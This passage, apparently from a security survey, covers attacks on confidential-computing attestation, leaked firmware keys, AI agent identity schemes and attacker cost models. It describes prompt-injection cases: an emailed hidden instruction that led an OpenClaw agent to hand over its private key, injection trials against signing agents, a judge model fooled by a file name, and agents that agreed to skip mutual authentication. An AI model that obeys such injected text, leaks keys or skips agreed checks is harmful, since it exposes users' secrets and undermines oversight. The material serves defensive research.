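TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Some of the Intel machines it defeated were fully updated, as their attestation status showed. AMD's newest processors can hide ciphertext from the hypervisor, but the interposer reads it directly from the memory connection. The team also used stolen keys to pass Nvidia's attestation while running AI workloads on a graphics processor with no protection. According to Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, the equipment costs $1,000.

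*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits a different weakness, which is that a processor can decrypt what it reads from memory but cannot check whether the data is current. The researchers' interposer discards selected writes, so the processor keeps using old data. On Intel TDX, they started their own virtual machine and replaced its recorded launch measurement with that of a trusted machine. The processor then signed a quote containing the false measurement. An optional stronger mode in TDX prevents attackers from reading other customers' machines this way, but not from forging the measurement.

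### What the prices leave out

The $159 price for DDRop covers the parts for one device in a batch of ten. It excludes assembly and research, which took nine people from three universities and Google. An imitator can avoid most of the research cost because the team published its designs and software. The price of attacking DDR5 therefore fell from about $1,000 with TEE.fail to $159 with DDRop in less than a year, although DDRop gives an attacker forged measurements instead of the attestation key that TEE.fail gives.

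None of these experiments measured the cost of getting physical access to the machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues list a dishonest technician, tampering during delivery, and a legal order as the likely routes. Any of these could cost much more than the interposer, or nothing extra for an attacker who already works in the data centre. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a figure of three minutes on site for TEE.fail, which a technician could fit into a routine repair.

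The experiments also can't measure how often criminals use such methods. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence of real attacks with TEE.fail. That is weak reassurance, because a quote signed with a stolen key looks exactly like a real one, and the DDRop researchers could restore a victim's memory to its original state.

### Quotes for machines that do not exist

A verifier accepts a quote if a certified key signed it, the nonce is fresh and the measurements match approved software. Someone who has extracted an attestation key can meet all three conditions on an ordinary laptop by copying the approved measurements, adding the verifier's nonce and signing the result. The attacker can invent as many servers as the verifier will accept and read everything that customers send to them. The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that any hacker could "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware".

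This is a class break, an attack on one device that works against many users. If an attacker spends $1,000 on equipment, extracts one key and deceives 500 customers, the equipment costs $2 per victim. An attacker who sniffs TPM wires can also reuse the equipment, but has to get hold of each victim's laptop.

A verifier can limit the attack by accepting only the company's own machines, which makes a key from a chip the attacker bought useless. AMD's quotes identify the chip, so a verifier could also look for an implausible number of machines on one processor. It would have to allow for the many virtual machines that one real server can run.

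An attacker may be able to divert a customer without forging anything. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. In the attack, a customer checks a legitimate server's quote but sends encrypted data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the quote to the connection, and none prevented the attack. It affects real services, including the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages with AI.

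### Breaking attestation with software

Several attacks published in 2026 need no interposer, so an intruder who has taken over a server from a distance could use them.

Mior, an attack from ETH Zurich, interferes with AMD's SEV-SNP while it starts up. The security processor normally fills in a table of who owns each part of memory. Mior diverts those entries to another device, such as a graphics card, and leaves the real protections switched off. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the researchers' own account, calls the attack software-only, though the attacker must control the hypervisor and start-up firmware. The server must also have such a card, as servers for AI models are likely to. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team could read and change a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. The team also made a malicious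 virtual machine produce genuine quotes with a harmless one's measurement. The tests covered one processor model.

The same report describes Skyfall, which lets a hypervisor read data that a protected machine leaves in the processor. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key, but they had altered the victim's kernel to pause at the right moment. They say a real attacker could reach that moment by running the machine one step at a time.

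AMD took responsibility for fixing both problems because its design assumes that the hypervisor and start-up firmware may be hostile. It planned to send server makers firmware fixes for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. Customers then have to wait for the server makers, which can take a long time. For example, heise online's *AMD fTPM bug* reports that some motherboard makers chose not to distribute a TPM fix that AMD had offered since 2022, possibly because installing it could lock BitLocker users out of their disks.

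Attestation can help customers through such delays, because a quote includes the firmware version and a customer can refuse old ones. To stop old, vulnerable firmware from posing as new, AMD gives each version a different signing key. The processor starts with a root secret and hashes it repeatedly, and newer versions receive a value after fewer hashes:

secret for version v = root secret hashed (255 − v) times

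Firmware version 9 gets the hash of version 10's secret, so version 10 can compute version 9's secret, but version 9 can't compute version 10's. Anyone with the root secret can compute every version's secret.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to obtain the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first with SEV-SNP. They began with a firmware-loading flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. They then found that the chip prevented software from reading the secret but not from writing to the place that holds it, and used this to work out the secret's value. With it, they could forge quotes for any firmware version, including fully patched ones.

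AMD said in April 2026 that it saw no need for action because the attack depends on the earlier flaw. That answer is unconvincing because AMD created version-specific keys so that a flaw in old firmware would not undermine newer versions, and its own threat model assumes an attacker can reinstall old firmware. A customer who requires the latest firmware gains little protection on a Milan server and would do better to refuse those processors.

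TPMs had a comparable problem. In August 2026, CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* described two flaws in the sample code that many TPM makers build on. Malware with administrator rights could use one of them to get a certificate for a false TPM key and then sign fraudulent quotes with that key. An attacker on an agent's server could thus gain an identity that looks hardware-protected. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* lists fixes that the company sent to computer makers between May and August. Of the 37 suppliers that CERT lists, 31 had not yet said whether the flaws affected them.

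### Leaked keys and test keys

Attackers who obtain the key that a chip trusts do not need to break the chip. In 2024 the security company Binarly disclosed PKfail, a problem with the platform key, which controls what secure boot accepts. Manufacturers had shipped hundreds of device models with test keys from a firmware supplier, some labelled "DO NOT TRUST". More than 200 models relied on one key whose private half someone had posted on GitHub, protected by a four-character password. An attacker with administrator rights on any of those machines could make secure boot accept malware without buying any equipment.

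Measured boot could still expose that attack, since the TPM records the keys secure boot uses and the software it loads. A 2023 leak from the computer maker MSI was more damaging. A ransomware group published stolen files, and Binarly found that they included the Intel Boot Guard keys for 116 MSI products. Boot Guard checks the first firmware a computer runs, and that firmware takes the first measurements. An attacker with the key and the ability to rewrite the firmware could sign a version that records false hashes. MSI could not replace the keys on products it had already sold, because their processors permanently record which key to trust.

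In 2025, Google researchers found that AMD processors used an insecure hash to check updates to their microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. The hash relied on an example key that NIST had published, and its weakness let anyone who controlled a server load malicious microcode. AMD could fix the flaw with an update.

Attackers can exploit some firmware flaws without first gaining access to the machine. In January 2024, the security company Quarkslab disclosed PixieFail, a set of nine flaws in widely used code for starting computers over a network. If a computer was set to start this way, an attacker on the same network could use some of the flaws to run code before the operating system loaded.

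### The dispute over physical access

Intel and AMD responded to the interposer attacks of 2025 by saying that their TEEs were never meant to withstand them. Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. Keysight, which makes test equipment, agrees in *Security Highlight* (2025) that the threat models have always excluded physical attacks. In practice the companies have been less strict, since both issued fixes after BadRAM. Shen and Qin suggest they did so because attackers can sometimes carry out that kind of attack with software.

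The exclusion removes part of the protection TEEs are supposed to give cloud customers. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose staff can open the servers. TEEs still protect the customer from an intruder who takes over the hypervisor remotely, once the provider has installed the fixes for attacks like Mior. The customer has to rely on the provider's locks, cameras and hiring for protection against its technicians.

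*TEE Anchor* proposes that organizations make that reliance explicit by endorsing particular machines. A customer could then reject a quote from a processor that no organization has endorsed, such as one an attacker has bought and taken apart. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) also aims to assure customers that their virtual machines are running in a data centre.

A company that runs an agent on its own server is in a better position because the people with physical access are its own staff, and the thieves it mainly fears are far away. If the server is in a locked room, the company can reasonably exclude attacks that require someone to open the case. A developer's laptop is different because thieves do steal laptops. If the laptop has a separate TPM and no PIN, a thief could extract its disk key in under a minute.

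The chip makers' answer does not help when the machine's owner is the attacker. WireTap affected Phala and Secret, two networks that run confidential programs on computers belonging to their participants. Attestation is supposed to assure users that these participants cannot read their data. But each participant can open their own computer without having to get past guards or risk interruption, and may profit from the data inside.

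The same problem affects a developer who sends an encrypted AI model to customers' own servers and relies on attestation to decide which servers get the decryption key. If the model is worth more to a customer than $1,000 of second-hand equipment and some weeks of a skilled engineer's time, attestation will not reliably keep it secret.

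## Experiments with agents that hold identities and signing keys

If an agent's keys are stored in its files, a thief who can copy those files doesn't need to attack any hardware. In February 2026, the security company Hudson Rock found that ordinary password-stealing malware had copied the configuration folder of a user of the open-source agent OpenClaw. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, in use since 2018, and had no feature aimed at OpenClaw. It collected files and folders with promising names.

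According to InfoStealers' *Hudson Rock Identifies Real-World Infostealer Infection Targeting OpenClaw Configurations*, the stolen files included a gateway bearer token and the private key that identified the user's device. The thief could use the token to pose as the user's client, or to connect to the agent directly if its port was open to the internet, and could use the key to sign messages as the device.

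Kaspersky's *Don’t get pinched* describes how Matvey Kukuy, who runs the company Archestra.AI, got a private key from a computer running OpenClaw without using malware. He emailed hidden instructions to an inbox the agent could read and asked it to check the mail, and the agent handed over the key. Users often give OpenClaw such secrets themselves. Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* reports more than 127 skills that request private keys or passwords, including the master passwords of password managers.

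### What a thief can do with each kind of identity

A bearer token is the weakest design because a copy works from any computer. A service can prevent this by tying the token to a private key. go-oidc-provider's *Sender constraint*, the documentation of a login server, describes two standard methods. One, called DPoP, works as follows:

1. The agent creates a key pair and proves to the login server that it holds the private key.
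2. The server issues a token that contains a hash of the public key.
3. For each request, the agent signs a short statement that includes the time, the web address and a hash of the token.
4. The service checks that the signature matches the key named in the token.

The other method makes a similar check when the agent opens an encrypted connection. With either method, a token copied from a log file is useless without the private key. But if the private key is also stored as a file, as it was in OpenClaw, a thief who copies the whole folder gets both. Keeping the key in a hardware keystore prevents this.

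SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying programs, avoids long-lived secrets. SPIRE, its reference implementation, runs a helper program on each machine. When an agent requests an identity, the helper uses the operating system to look up the agent's user account or container. If the details match an entry registered by an administrator, the agent receives a certificate that often lasts only an hour. The agent can keep the certificate's private key in memory, so a thief who copies the disk may not find it. However, malicious code inside the agent's process passes the same check and can keep obtaining new certificates.

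A certificate also doesn't show what the agent is running. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) point out in *Who Governs the Machine?*, a taxonomy of machine identity, that an agent could present a valid certificate while using a compromised model. They recommend hardware attestation for the riskiest agents and give the Trusted Agent Platform as an example. That platform is one layer of Omega, a system that Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) built for agents on rented servers and describe in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*.

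Omega runs many agents inside one protected virtual machine on an AMD processor and runs the model on an Nvidia graphics processor in protected mode. It measures the agent's code, the model, any fine-tuning files and the policy that limits what the agent may do, and binds these measurements into a single identity. Before sending any data, the user checks the platform's attestation quote and agrees on an encryption key with the platform. After each task, Omega returns a report covering the user's input and the result, and reuses its earlier measurements of everything that hasn't changed. Reuse saves time because attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6, while the input and result took 0.2.

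The table compares what a thief can do by copying files with what an attacker can do by taking over the running agent:

| Identity | After copying the agent's files | After taking over the running agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer token | Use it from anywhere until it expires or someone revokes it | The same |
| Token bound to a key in a file | The same, because the thief has the key too | The same |
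| Token bound to a key in a hardware keystore | Nothing | Make requests through the agent |
| SPIFFE certificate | Use it until it expires, if its key was on the disk | Keep obtaining new certificates |
| Identity bound to measured software | Nothing, unless the files hold other credentials | Act as the agent, within its policy |

Omega's policy is useful against the last kind of attacker because a separate program enforces it. Suppose a shopping agent reads a web page with an instruction to always buy guitars in pairs, and follows it. If the policy allows one purchase, Omega blocks the second, even though the agent's code and model still have their approved hashes. Omega can't block harmful actions that the policy permits, such as buying the wrong guitar.

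Bodea and colleagues tested an incomplete prototype, without the hardware barrier between agents and the platform or the boot measurements, both of which the design relies on. They proved mathematically that a valid report can come only from a genuine Omega system, but the proof assumes that the processor's own attestation works. The Mior attack on AMD's SEV-SNP shows that this assumption can fail. The design also does not cover physical attacks.

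A service could use such a report to decide whether to give an agent a secret or let it use a tool. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) cautions that the evidence is useful only to the extent that the service can interpret it. For example, a genuine hash of an agent's code doesn't help a bank that doesn't know which hashes to accept.

### Standards for agent identity

Standards bodies have finished some of the parts but have not agreed on how to combine them for agents. In February 2026, the NCCoE, a NIST cybersecurity centre, asked in its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* whether agent identities should be tied to particular hardware and how to issue and revoke agents' keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST planned a demonstration project.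 In November, the NCCoE was still inviting comments on the project's scope on its web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

In September, NIST (2026) finalized general guidance on protecting tokens. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that the guidance covers how US agencies and cloud providers should issue, check and revoke tokens securely.

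The IETF, which publishes internet standards, has already standardized DPoP. One person has submitted a newer proposal to the IETF as a draft. It would give an agent a short-lived, key-bound token for a single transaction. The token would contain a hash of the transaction's details, so an agent with permission to pay one supplier $500 could not use the token to pay another supplier $5,000. This would limit what a tricked agent could do, as well as a thief.

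Some products are arriving before the standards. Jadhav (2026) reports in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* that Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform combines agent identity and access controls with optional hardware monitoring.

### A misled agent with a hardware key

If OpenClaw had kept its keys in a hardware keystore, neither the malware nor Kukuy's email could have extracted them, but someone could still have emailed the agent instructions to sign something. In August 2026, Sambrook and Sovio tested this problem in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*. They call the keystore a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that has authority and uses it for the wrong person, because the keystore can't distinguish a request the operator wants from one prompted by a stranger's email.

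Their solution is a program that sits between the agent and the keystore. Suppose an operator has reviewed a patch and asks a coding agent to commit exactly that patch:

1. The operator registers the agent and lists the tools it may use. Unregistered programs cannot request signatures.
2. The program opens a session and stores the operator's exact instruction before the agent reads anything. In the tests, a session lasted five minutes and allowed 15 signatures.
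3. The operator registers the hash of the approved patch, using a command that the agent cannot see or run.
4. The agent reads the repository, applies the patch and requests a signature. The program checks that the session is still valid, that signatures remain and that the agent may use this tool.
5. The program hashes what the agent wants to sign and compares the result with the registered hash. If a malicious README has persuaded the agent to add a line, the hashes differ and the program refuses within a millisecond.
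6. The program checks whether the session includes content from outside sources, such as a web page.
7. A second language model, the judge, compares the request with the operator's original instruction. It sees details such as the file's name and size but not its contents, so text inside the file can't mislead it. It can block the request, approve it or report that it is unsure.
8. If the judge is unsure or the session includes outside content, a person must approve the request.
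9. The keystore signs, and the agent receives only the signature.

The fifth step provides the main protection. It allows a signature only if:

H(requested patch) = H(approved patch)

If the operator instead asks the agent to find and fix a bug, the patch doesn't exist yet, so there is no hash to register. In that case, the program requires a person's approval even if the judge flags no problem.

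None of these rules relies on the agent to enforce it, which matters because agents don't always follow instructions. In an experiment that Kurtz and Krawiecka describe, two agents had instructions to authenticate each other, but in one run they agreed to skip the check in one direction.

### The 144 trials

Sambrook and Sovio gave three language models ordinary signing tasks and hid an attacker's instructions in the material they read. The attacker had four goals: to get a signature on either of two wrong documents, to get another document signed before the main task, and to make the agent reveal a private key. Each model faced 12 combinations of task and goal four times each, making 144 trials across the three models.

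| Attacker's goal | Succeeded without the checks | Succeeded with them |
|---|---|---|
| A signature on a wrong document | 16 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
| A signature before the main task | 2 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| A copy of the private key | 8 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| All goals | 26 of 144 (18.1%) | 0 of 144 |

In the first two rows, the agent used the keystore interface even when the checks were off. Attackers still got 18 signatures in 108 trials, so isolating the key was not enough to stop them. The private-key row compares an agent that could read a key file with one that had no key file.

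The drop to zero is convincing for these attacks, mostly because any correct hash check would refuse them all. The operator had registered a hash in every protected trial, and every signing attack tried to get a different file signed. Thousands more trials would therefore add little. The trials provide no evidence about tasks where the operator can't register a hash.

The 18.1% is also not a typical success rate for real attacks, because the researchers told the models to follow all instructions without refusing and left out a fourth model on which only 1 of 48 attacks succeeded. These choices make sense for testing the checks, which go untested when a model refuses an attack.

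The models completed all ten harmless tasks both with and without the checks. Sambrook and Sovio also attacked the session system directly 80 times, for example by replaying an old login exchange or changing the stored instruction, and never succeeded.

In another experiment, the attacker changed the descriptions of the agent's tools instead of the documents. Without the checks, two of the models signed the wrong file in 17 of 18 trials, while the third never did. With a registered hash, no attack succeeded. The hash check works the same way here because it examines only the file, not why the agent chose it.

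### A file name that fooled the judge

Sambrook and Sovio then switched off the hash check and the human approval to see what the judge could do alone. In most of these trials, the user asked for a signature on contract.txt and the attacker tried to substitute another file:

| Substitute file | Succeeded with no checks | Succeeded with the judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| budget_leak.txt | 47 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
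| appendix_b.txt | 54 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| contract_v2_final_approved.txt | 45 of 60 | 44 of 60 |
| appendix_b.txt, when the user named no file | 19 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The first result is weaker evidence than the second, because the judge had instructions to block names containing words such as "leak". The name "appendix_b.txt" contains no suspicious word, and the judge still noticed that it was the wrong file. But when the attacker chose a plausible name for a later version of the contract, the judge approved the request in all 60 trials. The attack failed in 16 of them only because the agent did not carry it out.

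Hiding the file's contents from the judge prevents an attacker from using them to give it instructions, but leaves the judge with little to go on except the name, which an attacker can choose. Sambrook and Sovio therefore base the security guarantee on a hash that the operator registered in advance or, if there is none, on a person, rather than on the judge. The judge can still save that person some work by blocking clumsy attacks.

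### Speed and ways around the checks

The injection trials used a software emulator in place of a real keystore. Sambrook and Sovio also ran the system with a physical TPM, made by Infineon, to check that it worked and to measure its speed:

| | Emulated keystore | Physical TPM |
|---|---|---|
| One signature, without the judge | About 10 milliseconds | About 350 milliseconds |
| One signature, with the judge | About 1.07 seconds | About 1.41 seconds |
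| Average wait with 20 agents, without the judge | 0.17 seconds | 31 seconds |

The first two rows exclude the time needed to open a connection to the keystore. With 20 agents sharing the physical TPM, 67 of 100 requests failed because the chip was too slow to finish before sessions expired. With five agents, every request succeeded but took six seconds on average.

These speeds are acceptable for signing commits or releases a few times a day. They would be a problem for an agent that used the same chip to sign every web request, as DPoP requires. Even without the judge or any competing agents, 200 requests would add more than a minute of waiting. A company with many agents would need faster keystores or more of them.

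An operator can also undo the protection through a configuration mistake. Git and SSH can use a hardware key without going through the checks. If the agent can run shell commands on a machine where Git has access to the same key, it can get a signature with "git commit" and bypass everything except the keystore. Sambrook and Sovio tell operators to use separate keys for people and agents. Their tool signs a commit's contents and message rather than the complete commit, so Git couldn't verify its signatures without further work on the tool.

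The design does not try to defend against attackers who control the operating system's kernel or physically attack the keystore. It also assumes that the attacker can't use the operator's commands. An intruder with the operator's access could register the hash of a malicious release, much as the LiteLLM attacker used tokens stolen from engineers to start and approve a malicious release.

### Tying an action to a machine

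An auditor may later need to know what an agent did and what software it was running, and checks made before the action don't help with this. An agent can keep a signed log, but the agent's own software writes the log, and that software may be compromised. In the July 2026 study that tested TPM quotes for agents, Sokolov attached a record of an agent's action to a quote from the machine.

The record states what the agent did, who authorized it and what happened. The TPM's quote covers the hash of the outcome as well as the usual nonce and registers. Sokolov tried four cases:

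| Case | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The approved software state and a fresh nonce | Attested |
| A different value in the register for the model | Contested |
| An old quote in answer to a new nonce | Expired |
| A false outcome presented with a genuine quote | Rejected |

The fourth case ties the record to the machine. Suppose an agent refunds a customer $40 and someone later edits the record to read $400. The hash of the edited outcome no longer matches the one in the quote, so the verifier rejects the record. The quote can't correct a record that was false from the start, because the TPM signs whatever hash it receives. So the auditor also needs to know that the software that writes the records does so accurately and is among the measured components.

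Sokolov's verdicts on the machine are separate from whether anyone authorized the action. An agent could have a manager's approval for a refund while running a model that nobody approved. The log would look normal, and only the quote would show the problem. The experiment did not test unauthorized actions, because the sample record was authorized in every case.

An auditor also can't necessarily confirm the result by running the model again, because language models often choose words partly at random and may answer the same question differently. The quote can tie a particular answer to a particular machine, but it does not show that the model would always give that answer.

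Sokolov describes the result as a demonstration of feasibility because the TPM was emulated and the action record was synthetic. Using such records between companies would also require a common format, and *AI Identity* (2026) found that no standard for agents' audit logs had been widely adopted.

### Human approval and real attackers

Neither Sambrook and Sovio nor Sokolov studied agents in everyday use. The largest gap concerns the person who must approve a signature when the operator hasn't registered a hash. In Sambrook and Sovio's attack trials, nobody answered the approval requests, so the program refused them when time ran out. In the harmless trials, the test software approved such requests automatically. Nobody had to tell a malicious request from a legitimate one, as an approver at a real company would.

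An approver who is nearly always right can still let an attack through if there are enough attempts. Suppose an approver wrongly accepts 2% of malicious requests, and an attacker can cause 50 of them over several weeks. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one request succeeds is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

The real chance could be higher, because people who see the same prompt all day may stop reading it. Sambrook and Sovio acknowledge this danger, and their prototype does not limit how many requests a person receives. A useful experiment would mix a few malicious requests into an engineer's normal work for a month and count how many the engineer approved. It would also vary what the approver sees, because a file name alone could fool a person as easily as it fooled the judge.

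Neither study tested attacks on hardware. Sokolov had no physical chip, and Sambrook and Sovio used theirs only for integration and speed tests. Researchers have copied private keys from AMD's firmware TPMs with about $200 of equipment. An attacker who copied an agent's signing key this way could sign files on another computer, bypassing both the registered hash check and human approval.

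## What it costs an attacker to defeat each defence

An attacker with about $200 of equipment can copy the keys from one laptop's firmware TPM, but needs another two or three hours with the next laptop. A malicious release on PyPI costs its author about the same whether ten companies install it or ten thousand. A simple model separates the two kinds of cost:

total cost = F + n × c

An attacker's average cost per victim is F/n + c, where F is the fixed cost, which the attacker pays once, n is the number of victims, and c is the extra cost of each victim. A defence that adds $100,000 to F raises this average by $100 for an attack with 1,000 victims but by only $10 for one with 10,000, while a defence that adds $100 to c raises it by $100 regardless of the number of victims.

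Both F and c can include four kinds of cost, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Kind of cost | Examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Interposers, rented servers | Good, because researchers publish the prices of their parts |
| Access | Stolen tokens, false identities, entry to a data centre | Market prices for code-signing certificates, little for anything else |
| Labour | Finding a way in, writing malware, sorting stolen data | Experts' rough categories |
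| Risk of being caught | Arrest, seized servers | Individual cases |

The cost of equipment rarely stops a remote attacker. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) mentions RedVDS, which provided criminals with infrastructure for as little as $24 a month until Microsoft disrupted it.

In principle, an attacker's expected loss from arrest is the probability of arrest multiplied by the loss it would bring. Martin reports that Australian police have charged two men who allegedly belong to TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack on LiteLLM. A few arrests are not enough to estimate the probability, because nobody knows how many attackers remain free.

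### The price of a false signature

Windows warns users about programs without a valid signature from a trusted publisher, so criminals buy certificates in other people's names. CyberInsider's *Inside the Underground Market for EV Code Signing Certificates* reports research by the security company Intrinsec, which found "extended validation" certificates on sale for $2,000 to $6,500, with some sellers delivering within two to five days. DigiCert, a certificate authority, lists a genuine one at $699 a year, so criminals pay roughly three to nine times as much. The extra money buys an identity that passes the authority's checks, such as a defunct company's.

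These certificates require a hardware keystore, but criminals still use them to sign malware, without copying the key. Many sellers send the buyer a USB token with the key inside. Others keep the token plugged into their own computer and let the buyer use it over a network.

An earlier survey, Recorded Future's *The Use of Counterfeit Code Signing Certificates Is on the Rise*, found lower prices, with standard certificates at $295. Security Affairs reports that the most trusted kind of extended-validation certificate was $1,599 in the same survey. Stricter identity checks or higher demand might explain the higher prices for extended validation. The 2023 hardware rule cannot, because those certificates already required hardware.

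Criminals can also pay someone to sign their malware. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a group that created hundreds of accounts on Microsoft's cloud, very likely with stolen American and Canadian identities. The group used them to obtain more than 1,000 certificates from Microsoft's own signing service. Customers uploaded malware and got it back signed. The price list offered plans at $5,000, $7,500 and $9,000, and customers who paid more were served sooner. A screenshot of the order form shows somewhat different prices. The service helped spread malware including Vidar, which probably stole an OpenClaw user's keys in February.

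Each of the group's certificates lasted only 72 hours, which limited how long a customer could sign files but not how long Windows would accept them. *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a timestamp keeps a signature valid after its certificate expires, so the authority has to revoke the certificate to invalidate the signature. Microsoft revoked more than 1,000 of the group's certificates. In the paper's collection of 3.2 million signed malicious Windows files, authorities had revoked only 17.56% of the certificates used to sign malware.

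The same data give a rough idea of how much use attackers get from each certificate:

| How the attacker got the certificate | Certificates | Malicious files per certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Stole a publisher's key or gained access to its signing machine | 284 | 77 |
| Used a real company's or person's identity | 193 | 16 |
| Invented an identity | 125 | 12 |

A stolen key therefore seems more useful to an attacker than a purchased identity. However, the researchers could determine the cause of abuse for fewer than 3% of the 23,252 abused certificates from public authorities, and the rest may follow a different pattern.

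These prices apply to agents that people install as desktop applications. An attacker who wants to publish a Python or npm package needs an upload token instead, and there seems to be no comparable price list for those. The attackers of 2026 could find their tokens without buying them. Cline's were exposed to anyone who could write a GitHub issue, and LiteLLM had published its master key in a public repository.

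### How much labour an attack takes

The research organization RAND sorts attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", or OC. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, define them by the people, time and money available for one operation:

| Category | People and time | Budget, up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
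| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced people, several months | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups; also insiders, who have less money but more access |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

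Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts which attacks each category of attacker could carry out. The experts thought that even OC1 could exploit exposed credentials or compromise a software supply chain. They considered tampering with hardware before delivery much harder for OC1 and OC2, because it takes physical access or a relationship with a manufacturer. The study concerned theft of AI companies' research secrets, and its scores are opinions, not measurements. Still, the Cline attack, in which the attacker got in through a bug report, fits the experts' opinion about software.

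The budgets can also be misleading when an attacker reuses its tools. An earlier RAND report on protecting AI models cites an estimate of $500,000 to buy or develop a way to take over the Chrome browser. A state that already owns one pays far less to use it again. Spread over 50 operations, the original cost would be $10,000 per operation.

AI should reduce attackers' labour costs, but there is little published evidence of how much. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*, reports Amazon's view that generative AI is already changing what malicious packages look like. Amazon warns about how well attackers disguise malware but does not say how many hours AI saves them.

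### Two worked examples

LiteLLM's malicious release of October 2026 had about 49,000 downloads. It would have reached about 1,000 organizations if the ratio of downloads to organizations was the same as in the March attack. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that the March releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organizations, and PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of those releases, or about 48 per organization.

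This estimate is weak because researchers' figures for March vary considerably. One of them, hundreds of thousands of exposed release pipelines, may be too high to be consistent with PyPI's download count.

The costs have to be assumptions. Suppose the attacker is a single professional who spends RAND's whole OC2 budget of $10,000, and that sorting and testing each victim's stolen credentials costs $1. Then:

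10,000 + 1,000 × 1 = $11,000, or $11 per victim

If the release reached only 100 organizations, the attacker's average cost per organization would rise to $101. A waiting period before installation raises this average by reducing n, the number of organizations the release reaches.

For the physical attack, suppose the attacker buys $1,000 of equipment, spends $9,000 on labour and pays a dishonest technician $5,000 for access to each server. The $1,000 is what researchers paid in the laboratory, and the other two figures are assumptions. For 1,000 servers:

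10,000 + 1,000 × 5,000 = $5,010,000, or $5,010 per victim

The attacker can avoid most of these visits by extracting an attestation key and using it to pass off fake servers as genuine. Assume the attacker buys a server for $5,000, extracts its key at home, and spends $10 luring each customer to a fake server.

| Attack | F | c | One victim | 1,000 victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious release | $10,000 | $1 | $10,001 | $11,000 |
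| Visit to each server | $10,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 | $5,010,000 |
| Reused attestation key | $15,000 | $10 | $15,010 | $25,000 |

The ranking for 1,000 victims does not depend much on the assumed bribe. The physical attack would be as cheap as the malicious release only if a visit cost as little as $1. However, reusing a key works only against verifiers that accept any genuine chip. To attack a company that accepts only its own machines, the attacker would still have to pay for a visit.

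For a single victim, the costs are close enough that the attacker's choice may depend on who the victim is. A malicious release reaches only those who install it, which a bank that pins every package will not do. But if one of the bank's servers holds keys worth $1 million, spending $15,000 on a visit is a good investment.

In these examples, AI would reduce the cost of the malicious release by a much larger share than the cost of the server visits. Suppose it did 90% of the labour in F, and that all $10,000 of the release's fixed cost was labour. The release would then cost $2,000 instead of $11,000. The 1,000 server visits would still cost more than $5 million, because the technician's price would not change.

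### Attacks against defences

The table below assumes that each defence is well configured, so the installer rejects releases without the expected signature or provenance record, services reject machines that fail attestation, and the operator has installed the latest firmware. "Altered host" means that an attacker has changed the operating system or hypervisor under the agent. Measured boot covers only start-up, and the TEE isolates the agent without checking which packages it loads.

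| Attack | Signature check | Provenance policy | Hardware keystore | Measured boot | TEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen upload token | Stopped, if the thief cannot also sign | Stopped: the official pipeline made no record | Unaffected: the registry accepts the token alone | Unaffected: packages load after start-up | Unaffected: the malware runs inside the TEE |
| Captured pipeline | Unaffected: the pipeline signs the malware | Dearer: the record must name the expected source and workflow | Dearer: the intruder can sign only while connected | Unaffected: packages load after start-up | Unaffected: the malware runs inside the TEE |
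| Copied signing key | Unaffected: the signature is valid | Stopped, if the build platform signs records with another key | Stopped, except by an attack on the hardware | Unaffected for packages | Dearer, if the key is used only inside a TEE |
| Altered host | Unaffected: the host can skip the check | Unaffected: the record describes the build, not the host | Dearer: the intruder can use the key but not copy it | Stopped, if the change came before start-up | Stopped, if only the hypervisor changed |
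| Physical access | Unaffected: the attacker needs no release | Unaffected: the attacker needs no release | Dearer: copying the key takes equipment and time | Dearer: starting another system no longer unlocks the disk | Dearer: the attacker needs an interposer or similar equipment |
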